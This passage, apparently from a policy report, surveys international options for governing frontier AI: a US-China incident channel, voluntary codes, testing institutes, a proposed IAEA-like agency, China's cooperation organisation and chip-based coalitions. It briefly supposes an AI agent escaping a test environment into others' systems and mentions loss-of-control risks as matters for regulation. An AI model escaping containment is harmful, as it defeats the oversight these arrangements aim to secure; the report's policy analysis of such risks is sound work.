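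The two leaders met in Washington a few days later and agreed on a regular dialogue and an incident channel. The dialogue is for exchanging "views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead does not open its technology to a rival (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The American side, at least, treats the talks as a way to handle accidents, not to slow anyone down.

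Neither government has published the channel's requirements. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other. By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

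Governments have been more exact about nuclear accidents. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, they adopted a convention on early notification, which both the United States and China later joined. It requires the state where an accident happens to report the time, the place and what went wrong if dangerous radiation could cross a border. A comparable AI rule might cover any agent that gets out of a test environment and into someone else's systems. The United States and China would also have to answer each other's calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined to speak to the American defense secretary.

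A more basic difficulty, according to Lee and Hedlin, is that neither government receives the information it would need to pass on. American companies have no federal duty to report it. China's government has wide powers over its companies and has recently required safety tests and protection against loss of control. But it divides oversight among several ministries and agencies, and has no central body that specialises in AI safety. A national reporting law in each country would therefore help the channel more than another summit would.

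The November meeting in Shenzhen added little in writing. Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). It isn't clear whether officials held a session of the dialogue there. Afterwards Bessent announced an understanding about military AI, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said in one sentence that it applied to "any military decisions", which would include a drone choosing a single target, and in another that it applied only to launching major operations. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, no written statement released after the talks included the understanding, so nobody can settle which version the leaders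 meant. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi had agreed on something narrower, human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included that in its written account.

Xi called in Shenzhen for China and the United States to coordinate against AI safety risks (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Trump told the other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation", but told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate rules for safety. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the economist Guo Shan judged that safety talks had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. The scandal had set off a quarrel inside the Trump administration that left Beijing unsure whom to talk to. As of early December 2026, Trump and Xi were next due to meet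 at the G20 summit near Miami in the middle of the month. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and has said it will put AI at the centre of its agenda (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026)).

### Codes, institutes and a treaty

Three older arrangements bring in more countries.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it can require | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
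| G7 Hiroshima Process (2023) | Companies that choose to follow its code | Nothing by law | Anyone who reads the companies' own reports |
| Network of AI safety institutes (2024) | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Nothing by law | Institutes, where a developer gives them access |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | States that ratify it, including non-European ones | National measures to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | The parties, using one another's reports |

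The G7 began the Hiroshima Process under Japan's presidency and published its code of conduct in October 2023. Under the code's 11 points, developers should, among other things, test their models for dangers before release, watch for misuse afterwards, share information about incidents and protect the models from theft. The code is voluntary, but governments can use its text as a draft for their own laws, which would give companies similar duties in different countries without a common regulator.

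The safety institutes can examine AI models directly, which nobody does under the Hiroshima code. Their network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founders were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore and the United States; China was not among them. By then, several institutes had tried joint testing on one of Meta's openly available models, because a government is unlikely to trust a foreign test result if its own staff would have got a different one. In December 2025 the members removed "safety" from the network's name, which now refers to measurement, evaluation and science.

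The institutes' budgets limit what they can do. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main American testing centre at $15 million and that of Britain's institute at almost $90 million. Yet American developers released dozens of notable models in 2025, while British developers released only one. Allies that relied on the American government to check American models would be depending on the tester with the smaller budget.

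The Council of Europe's convention is the only one of these instruments that can legally bind a state. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024, and the United States under Biden was among the first to sign. Parties must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, give people a way to complain, and consider whether to ban particular uses. Public authorities must comply, but each party may choose whether to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or use other measures that serve the same aims.

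The convention's exemptions exclude most of what matters for frontier safety. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also leaves out research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would therefore not normally cover a dangerous training run inside a laboratory. The parties meet to discuss one another's reports, but no court or inspectorate enforces the text. Even if the United States ratified the convention, it would do little to restrain an American frontier developer.

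### One body or many

Klein and Patrick, like Brookings, expect a network of institutions to suit AI better than a single authority. They call such a network a regime complex. Climate policy works this way, with treaties, a scientific panel, several funds, development banks and coalitions of cities.

They give three reasons why the arrangement suits AI. Governments have to work on several unrelated problems at once, from explaining the science to limiting military uses, and one institution would struggle with them all. Membership can vary with the subject, so every state can help share the benefits while a few capable states handle a technical danger. And governments can start with non-binding principles, because treaties take years to negotiate and ratify.

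Klein and Patrick also admit two drawbacks. With nobody coordinating the work, institutions duplicate some of it and leave gaps elsewhere. Governments that dislike one body can also turn to one that suits them better or set up a rival, which is a particular danger between the United States and China. Klein and Patrick warn that cyberspace shows how far such splits can go.

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp had treated the choice as an open question in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They drew on the history of trade, environmental and security agreements and compared the options on six criteria:

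- **Political power.** A central body has more authority over states and over competing institutions.
- **Efficiency and participation.** One organisation costs less to run than many, and a poor country can afford to send delegates to it.
- **Slowness and brittleness.** A large central body takes long to set up, adapts slowly and can fail as a whole.
- **Breadth against depth.** Strict duties put states off, so a body that wants every state as a member may have to settle for weak ones.
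- **Forum shopping.** With many bodies, states can choose the venue that suits them, which may break a deadlock or weaken the rules.
- **Coordination.** A central body can keep policies consistent, though separate institutions sometimes manage this on their own.

In 2020 they concluded that a well-designed central body could do good if it covered a coherent set of issues, but that locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. Neither paper rules out a strong authority for one narrow purpose. Klein and Patrick say that some tasks may need entirely new institutions, and they list preparing for the dangers of AGI among the tasks to be done. Frontier safety is narrow enough to meet the 2020 paper's condition, since it concerns a few developers and one kind of system. It is a harder case on the other criteria. The rules would have to be strict and bind at least the United States and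 China, so the authority could not avoid the trade-off between broad membership and strict rules by admitting only willing countries. It would also have to keep up with models that change every few months. The scholarly argument for many bodies is therefore strong for AI policy in general but much less decisive for a rule about the most dangerous training runs.

### Whether any of this could stop a dangerous project

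The main objection to this approach is that none of its international tools can stop a dangerous project. Alerts let one side notify the other that something has gone wrong, the code is voluntary, the institutes depend on developers' cooperation, and the convention mostly leaves laboratories alone. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told the Security Council that no member could contain the threat alone. At the same meeting, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for common international standards, although new rules would restrict their companies (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

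Defenders of national authority can reply that the US and Chinese governments already have the power to stop AI systems. The Commerce Department took two frontier models offline in an evening, and China's government has even wider powers over its companies. A world authority, including the new institution that a Nordic-led group of states has called for, would have no police and would depend on the same two governments to carry out its orders. They can argue that a treaty will not make these governments act against their will, and that if they are willing, they can act under their own laws and tell each other what they have done.

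The reply is right about who would have to enforce an order, but it leaves out two difficulties. First, each government would want proof that its rival was also holding back, and a channel that carries only what each side chooses to report cannot provide it. Second, the June order was easy to issue partly because it did little to set the United States back against China. An order to abandon the country's most promising training run would set it back much more.

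The other difficulty is that a government may be running the dangerous project itself. Courts and legislatures can sometimes restrain their own state's military programme, but they may not know it exists. A foreign government that suspected such a programme could use the channel to ask about it, but would have no right to inspect it.

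## The case for a new agency open to all states

Only a treaty could give outsiders a right to inspect. One group of governments wants UN members to consider creating an institution, open to any state, that would help with these inspections.

### The call of September 2026

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the proposal on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. The signatories of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) make three demands:

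- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

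The last demand goes furthest, but it asks governments only to explore creating an institution that "enables" verification, and the call mentions no power to punish. Such an institution might send its own inspectors, or it might only write the procedures that national institutes use to check companies.

It also sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out. A capability threshold, such as the ability to break into well-defended networks without help, is harder to apply than a compute threshold because someone has to test the model, and the developer usually sees the result first. The institution could convene states in time only if developers had to report such results.

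The president of the European Commission and 21 leaders from 20 countries signed at the launch, including both the president and the prime minister of Finland. Eleven of the countries are European, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The other nine are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Nine more countries signed soon afterwards, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*.

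Støre and Stubb held an online meeting on 28 October to decide what to do next. Leaders from 31 countries took part, and experts from interested states will discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested starting with a pilot in which willing countries share reports of serious failures and near misses, as airlines and aviation authorities do.

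The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch. France and Britain have since worked with the organisers in other ways. In November France signed a "Paris call for AI safety and security" with five governments that had signed the September call and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies promised to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that Google and Meta had not signed and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. Britain and Norway agreed the same month to look for ways their initiatives could reinforce each other, though the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal obligations. Neither the United States nor China has backed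 either call.

### Why membership should be open to all

Wong gave the usual reason for signing, which is that the risks cross borders and so effective safeguards need international cooperation (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). That is a good argument for common rules, but it doesn't show that every state needs to be a member, since an agreement among perhaps ten states could cover nearly all frontier development today.

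A better argument for open membership is that more states will become relevant. A developer that cannot get permission for a training run in one country can look for another with enough chips and electricity. The United Arab Emirates, which signed the call, is building a very large data-centre complex with American companies. The cost of training a model of a given ability also keeps falling, so more countries will be able to host a dangerous project later. It would be easier to get them to join before they have such a project to protect.

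Advocates also appeal to fairness. When the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in July, Secretary-General António Guterres said that most nations had had no say in decisions that would shape their futures, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. A government without a testing institute has to trust a foreign company or regulator that says a model is safe. Membership in the agency could give that government access to test results and a vote on the rules. Governments that helped to write a rule may also be more willing to enforce it.

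However, a body open to every state may have to settle for weak duties, a trade-off between breadth and depth that Cihon, Maas and Kemp described. Supporters of a new agency can point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a counterexample, since it has about 180 member states and applies strict rules to most of them. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), and Guterres said in 2023 that he would favour an AI agency inspired by it.

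### How the International Atomic Energy Agency works

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1953, and it opened in 1957. It offered states help with civil nuclear technology if they accepted checks that they were not using it for weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made those checks compulsory for every party without nuclear weapons.

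1. **Agreement.** The state signs a safeguards agreement with the agency that covers all nuclear material in its peaceful activities.
2. **Declaration.** It reports how much material it has and where, describes the design of its facilities, and keeps the accounts up to date.
3. **Inspection.** Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. They weigh and sample material, and use seals and cameras to learn whether anyone has moved it between visits.
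4. **Referral.** If the agency's 35-member Board of Governors finds that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council. A majority vote is enough, and no country has a veto on the Board.

The accounting rests on simple arithmetic:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships out 60 kg and has 471 kg at the end. It should have 480 kg, so 9 kg are unaccounted for. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb, so it would want an explanation. At plants that handle tonnes of plutonium, measurement errors alone can exceed 8 kg, which is one reason the IAEA also uses seals and cameras. It aims to detect the loss of the most dangerous material within about a month.

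For a long time inspectors concentrated on what states had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly in undeclared buildings at a site they had visited regularly. In response, the agency introduced an Additional Protocol in 1997, which lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples to look for traces of hidden work. The protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

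Referral to the UN Security Council has a mixed record. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The IAEA Board reported Iran to the Council in February 2006, by 27 votes to 3, and the Council imposed sanctions that December, more than four years after the exposure. In 2011 the Board reported Syria over a suspected secret reactor, with Russia and China voting against, and the Council did nothing.

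### What would carry over to AI

The first three steps have fairly close counterparts in AI. A state could agree to declare its large data centres and training runs, and inspectors could compare the declarations with the equipment and its records. A training run near the frontier uses too many chips to hide easily in an ordinary office. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what Nvidia's H100 achieves in practice, the 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP run from the start of this report needs 2.25 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chips running for three months. The nuclear accounting formula works for chips too, because nobody can copy a chip. Monitoring devices built into the chips might also help, if states trusted them.

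The formula fails for the finished model because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. The opening and closing stocks then still match, whereas stolen plutonium would leave a gap in the accounts. The copy is also easy to move, since a model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a two-terabyte file. It fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a connection of ten gigabits a second can send it abroad in about 27 minutes.

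Because AI models can be copied, theft is more serious and harder to notice. Controlling plutonium works because someone who steals a bomb design still needs the material, whereas a stolen model is already the finished product and takes far fewer chips to run than to train. An AI agency would therefore have to do most of its work before and during training, and inspect how well companies protect their models from theft. It would have very little left to control once a company published a model for anyone to download.

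Inspectors would also find it harder to tell permitted work from forbidden work in AI than in nuclear energy. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons usually need about 90 per cent, and inspectors can measure the difference with instruments. An AI model that finds software flaws for owners to repair can also find them for attackers. The agency would have to judge what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold and who has access to it, and experts disagree about all three. It would also have to revise its thresholds regularly, whereas nuclear inspectors have used the same standard of 8 kg of plutonium for decades.

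The biggest difference between the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and an AI agency is who would have to accept inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They have opened some civil facilities voluntarily, but the IAEA has no authority over their weapons. Its main task is to stop other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. An AI agency would have to inspect the leading states, because their laboratories have the most dangerous models. If it followed the IAEA model and exempted the United States and China, it would miss nearly all frontier development.

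The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a better precedent on this point. It gives the same duties to all 193 parties, and Russia and the United States destroyed their declared stockpiles under international inspection. But those two governments had already lost interest in chemical weapons as a military tool, while the American and Chinese governments are still interested in advanced AI.

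### What the UN has built

The UN has so far chosen something much weaker than either precedent. In 2023 Guterres appointed an advisory body of 39 experts to propose how the world should govern AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a training network, a global fund, a data framework and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

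The experts considered an international AI agency and declined to recommend one at that stage. They wrote that if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, states might need a stronger institution that could monitor, verify and enforce. Supporters of the September call can cite the attack on Hugging Face as a sign that this has now happened. Whether the attack was serious enough is a political judgement, since the experts gave no test for when states would need such an institution.

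UN members agreed in principle to create the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, and set out the details in a resolution in August 2025. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members serve in a personal capacity, and under the resolution their work must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. They have no right to see unpublished models or company records. When the panel published its first thematic brief in September, on the risks of AI agents, Guterres could only encourage experts from frontier laboratories to engage with it, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*.

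The Global Dialogue brought nearly 4,000 participants to Geneva for two days in July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Estonia's ambassador said that the objective was to understand differences better, not to eliminate them. Guterres set out four priorities:

- **Safety.** Countries should agree on minimum standards for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate them.
- **Human rights.** People must make the final decision in high-stakes matters such as justice, health care and policing.
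- **Capacity.** A global fund should pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in poorer countries.
- **Transparency.** Companies should disclose how much carbon, water and land their systems use.

Guterres also proposed a child safety pledge, under which companies would test any system that children can access and submit to independent oversight. By then, more than 20 countries had nominated centres for the training network. The Dialogue covers only civilian AI, so even if it had the power to make rules, they would not apply to a military project.

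Interest in AI has nonetheless grown quickly. It came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate in September, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. A new agency could use the panel's evidence to set its thresholds, and governments could negotiate its treaty on the sidelines of the Dialogue. States would still have to decide separately to create it, because neither the panel nor the Dialogue can become an inspectorate on its own.

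### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile founded an organisation that any state may join. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Guterres attended the ceremony, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Seven more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed two weeks later (Fudan University, 2026). Dominica also joined, bringing the total to 37, and the organisation had 38 members by November.

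SESEC, a European project that follows technical standards in China, gives the most detailed account of the organisation's structure in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. It lists 37 members: 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and South Africa, but not India or any EU country. A Chinese estimate puts the members' share of the world's population and territory at nearly half.

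A Council of members makes decisions, and a Secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. The Council can admit observers and set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. The organisation's three priorities are to help developing countries build AI skills, match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support the UN's role in governing the technology. Its founding agreement refers to beneficial, safe and fair AI, but none of these priorities involves inspecting laboratories or restricting what developers may build.

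The organisation's commitment to national sovereignty makes it an unlikely place for such powers. Its Council could set up a working group on frontier safety, which might be useful because China takes part and has to listen to other governments there. But China is the only member with frontier developers. SESEC notes that most other members have limited technical capabilities, and leaves open whether they will shape the organisation's standards or adopt Chinese ones.

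Many members may find that acceptable, because the organisation offers them technology and training now, while the September call proposes inspections of models that other countries build. A new agency that wanted members in Africa and Asia would probably have to offer similar benefits, as the IAEA did when it promised help with nuclear power.

### Vetoes, delay and rival blocs

Critics doubt that such an agency could act against the United States or China, because both have vetoes in the Security Council. France argued in the Council in September that frontier AI belongs on the Council's agenda because the technology makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, but the two countries would keep their vetoes even if every member agreed.

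States can partly get around a veto. In 2017 Russia used its veto to end a UN investigation into who had used chemical weapons in Syria. In June 2018 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted, 82 to 24, to let their own inspectorate name those responsible, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. An AI agency could have similar rules, under which a majority votes to publish a finding and each government then decides whether to restrict trade with the violator. This approach worked against Syria, a poor country with few allies, but governments would need far more courage to cut off the supplier of most of the world's advanced AI.

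Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies continued unchecked, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He would rather see the EU and the United States enforce the laws they already have, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, welcomed the call for coordination but wanted faster action. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) urged every country to license AI systems, hold developers liable, halt the most dangerous research and bar companies that ignore safety from its market.

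The IAEA's history supports the complaint about speed. The agency opened more than three and a half years after the speech that proposed it, and compulsory inspections came over a decade later. If an AI agency proposed in December 2026 took as long to open, and Chinese developers stayed no more than nine months behind American ones, Chinese developers would match the best models of that month almost three years before the agency opened.

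Supporters can reply that governments can pursue national laws and an agency together. They could start licensing models at home while they negotiate, and the agency would later have working national systems to inspect. Singapore's incident-reporting pilot, for example, needs no treaty. Treaties can also be designed to change quickly. Under the Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on substances already covered, and the new limits bind every party. An AI treaty with that rule could keep its thresholds current, but the rule would not shorten the first negotiation, which causes most of the delay.

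The third danger is that several organisations will claim to speak for the world. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes two diverging paths, one led by China and built on open-source models and development, the other led by the United States and built on export controls. Several countries don't fit neatly into either. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa belong to the Shanghai organisation and signed the September call, while Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both the Shanghai organisation and GPAI. Many governments evidently don't want to choose, and a UN agency might suit them better than either camp. China could join one without giving up its own organisation.

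The United States is a harder problem because it rejects global governance of AI altogether. The IAEA's history offers some hope. The United States and the Soviet Union founded it together during the Cold War because both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading and neither had to give up its own. The United States and China might likewise agree to keep the most dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals, and an agency could begin with rules on theft and incident reports, which would restrict them little. Limits on their own training runs would be harder to agree on, and an agency that waited for both countries to accept them might never open.

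## The case for a coalition of willing states

A smaller group of states could adopt the same safety rules without waiting for everyone else. Members would give one another benefits, such as advanced chips, the best models or the right to sell AI products in their markets, and withhold them from states that refuse the rules. Outsiders would then have a selfish reason to join, and staying out would become a greater disadvantage with each new member.

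### Access in exchange for safety

The reward is meant to stop free-riding. A state outside the coalition enjoys much of the safety that members' efforts produce, and its companies can take business from members' companies. Shlomit Wagman, who once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), called this a collective action failure in Fortune (2026). In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar remedy for climate change, a club of countries that cut their emissions and put a tariff on imports from everyone else. In Nordhaus's model, even a small tariff could sustain a large club.

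Whether a state does better inside depends on three amounts. Call the yearly value of full access *a*, the yearly cost of following the rules *c*, and the share of the access a state could get anyway *s*, through older chips, smuggling or another supplier. Inside, the state gets *a* − *c*. Outside, it gets *s* × *a*. It does better inside when

*a* > *c* ÷ (1 − *s*)

The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

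| State | Cost of the rules | Share of access it keeps outside | Access must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importer with no other good supplier | $4 billion | 20% | $5 billion |
| Importer with a rival supplier | $4 billion | 60% | $10 billion |
| State with its own frontier developers | $40 billion | 90% | $400 billion |

Suppose access is worth $8 billion a year to each importer. The first gets $4 billion inside the coalition and $1.6 billion outside, so it joins. The second also gets $4 billion inside but $4.8 billion outside, so it stays out. The coalition could persuade it to join with a yearly grant of a little more than $0.8 billion, or by bringing in the rival supplier. The third state has little reason to join for access, because it already makes most of what the coalition could offer. The example leaves out the safety a state gains when others hold back, because the state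 gets most of that benefit whether or not it joins.

The size of the founding group matters too. If access to the whole world market were worth $20 billion to the first importer, and access to half of it were worth half as much, that country would join only once the coalition covered more than a quarter of the market. A small founding group would need to control something that nobody else can supply.

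Countries without frontier developers also have rival offers, including China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) described a September statement by G20 ministers as the beginnings of an American answer to China. The statement covered subjects such as innovation policy and investment in supply chains. The more such offers a country has, the more a coalition must give that country in return for agreeing to strict rules.

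### Coalitions led by the United States

The Biden administration tried part of this bargain with its short-lived chip-export scheme, which covered advanced chips and the storage of advanced model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), close allies faced almost no restrictions. Countries in the middle group faced caps on chip purchases, but buyers could exceed them by meeting security standards. The scheme therefore offered access in return for good behaviour, though this mostly meant protecting against theft and diversion.

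Its successor, Pax Silica, has members but no comparable safety bargain. The State Department announced this supply-chain initiative in December 2025 with eleven signatories. Fifteen countries have now signed, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon*. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes the initiative's aim as competing with China. American laboratories depend on the Dutch and Taiwanese firms that dominate chip-making, as well as on South Korea for fast memory and Japan for specialised chemicals. A coalition that included these countries could deny an outsider nearly everything needed to build a modern AI data centre.

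*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies use their power over the chip supply chain for AI safety. By O'Keefe's count, these countries contribute more than 90% of the chain's value. They would form the core of a coalition that most other states could join by accepting three commitments: regulating frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes; sharing its benefits, especially with poorer members; and using export controls to keep outsiders from undercutting the agreement.

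A central organisation would write the standards and each government would put them into its own law. The organisation's inspectors, other members' reviewers and, less openly, the intelligence services of powerful members would look for violations. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software.

Sharing the benefits is the hardest commitment to design. O'Keefe suggests subsidised access to models, dedicated computing capacity, training and cash, with the receiving countries helping to decide what they need. But a country that has received chips or copies of models could leave the coalition and keep them. Members could avoid this by providing models only over the internet, so that the supplier could cut off access. This would make the penalty easy to apply, but it would also make the reward less attractive, and governments might reasonably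 value such access less after the US government's order against two Anthropic models in June 2026.

O'Keefe also concedes that the arrangement works best when private companies do most frontier development, because governments may go easy on their own projects. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should be members, but warns that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the agreement unless China joined.

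In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", a coalition with a different main purpose. Democracies would seek a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing the supply chain, developing AI quickly and blocking their adversaries' access to chips. They would use the lead to achieve military superiority, and would offer AI's benefits to a growing group of countries that supported their strategy to promote democracy. Eventually, their rivals would be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same offer. Countries would gain access mainly by giving political support, whereas under O'Keefe's plan they would gain it by regulating their developers.

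Amodei's later version, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), gives safety rules a larger role. It calls for mandatory independent testing of the largest models for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. Governments could block a model that failed. Coalition members would coordinate these rules, share chips, defend one another, and reject AI-powered repression, while each kept full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with democracies and later admit countries less like them that met its standards.

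Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that the coalition is still a closed group facing a global danger. A pathogen designed with AI would spread through member and non-member countries alike. The coalition could not see inside the laboratories of states it had excluded. Developing countries, many of them badly exposed to biological and cyber attacks, appear in Amodei's June essay mainly as recipients of benefits. Ryan wants a body broader than any one coalition to hold the power to certify or restrict the most dangerous systems. Amodei can answer that the coalition is meant to grow, ideally to include the whole world. But countries that join late would have to accept rules that others wrote, and China would have to accept them from a group formed partly to outcompete it.

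### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that certifies whole jurisdictions. It would check whether a country, whatever its political system, has adopted the agreed standards and can reliably enforce them, and would leave national regulators to supervise companies. Foreign inspectors would then see fewer commercial secrets, which should make the arrangement easier for the United States and China to accept.

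The standards could require three kinds of licence:

- for developing and releasing a model above a compute threshold;
- for companies that train such models, which would have to prove that their security is good enough;
- for large data centres, which could not rent computers to unlicensed developers.

Their example threshold, 10²⁴ FLOP, is a tenth of the figure in the EU's AI Act, and they expect regulators to adjust it. A country too small to monitor its own companies could ask the organisation to do so.

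Members could use trade to put pressure on an uncertified country by refusing to import products whose supply chains include its AI and refusing to sell it chips or models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a related proposal that would bar uncertified states from importing advanced chips at all.

Such sanctions often fail because each government prefers to let others bear the cost. Trager and colleagues would therefore make enforcement a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with uncertified states could lose its own certificate. Once members had written the restrictions into national law, these would apply by default, and politicians would have to act to stop them. But the same rule makes the arrangement fragile. If one very large market left, the remaining members would have to stop trading with it or give up the condition,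 and Trager and colleagues accept that a few such departures could bring down the stronger system.

Trager (2026) returned to the idea in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, proposing a body that governments could create within months by a summit declaration, without a treaty. It would set standards, certify the countries that met them and ask members to trade AI technology only with those countries. Members might have to ban the release of models that pose serious biological risks, require outside safety tests, and allow AI systems to build their successors only under strict supervision and with a way to stop them. Trager thinks China and the United States would probably join, especially if their trading partners did.

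Trager points out that laws are public, so nobody needs to send inspectors to learn whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents. It is harder to learn whether the companies obey. The body would use data from firms that rent out computing power and information that developers agree to share, but both groups have an interest in the outcome.

A country's published laws would also reveal little about its military projects. The 2023 proposal covers only civilian AI, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that AI laws repeatedly exempt defence and national security, where the rules are often unpublished. A government could therefore hold a valid certificate while its army trained a dangerous model.

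### How the Financial Action Task Force presses other countries

Trager's main precedent is the FATF, which the G7 created in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It has no treaty and cannot fine anyone. Its membership has nevertheless grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The pressure works in stages:

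1. The FATF publishes its standards, which members revise by consensus.
2. Assessors, mostly officials from other countries, examine a country's laws and how well it applies them.
3. A country with serious gaps goes on a "grey list" and agrees to a plan for fixing them. The worst cases go on a "black list", and the FATF tells governments to treat business with them as high-risk.
4. Banks become more cautious. A bank that mishandles a risky customer can face enormous fines and lose the partners it needs to make payments in dollars, so many banks raise their charges or leave.
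5. The country changes its laws, assessors check the changes and the FATF removes it from the list.

Non-members felt this pressure first. In June 2000 the FATF named 15 countries and territories as uncooperative, and it added eight more the following year. By October 2006 it had removed all 23. One of them, the Pacific island state of Nauru, had licensed about 400 banks with no physical offices and abolished them to get off the list.

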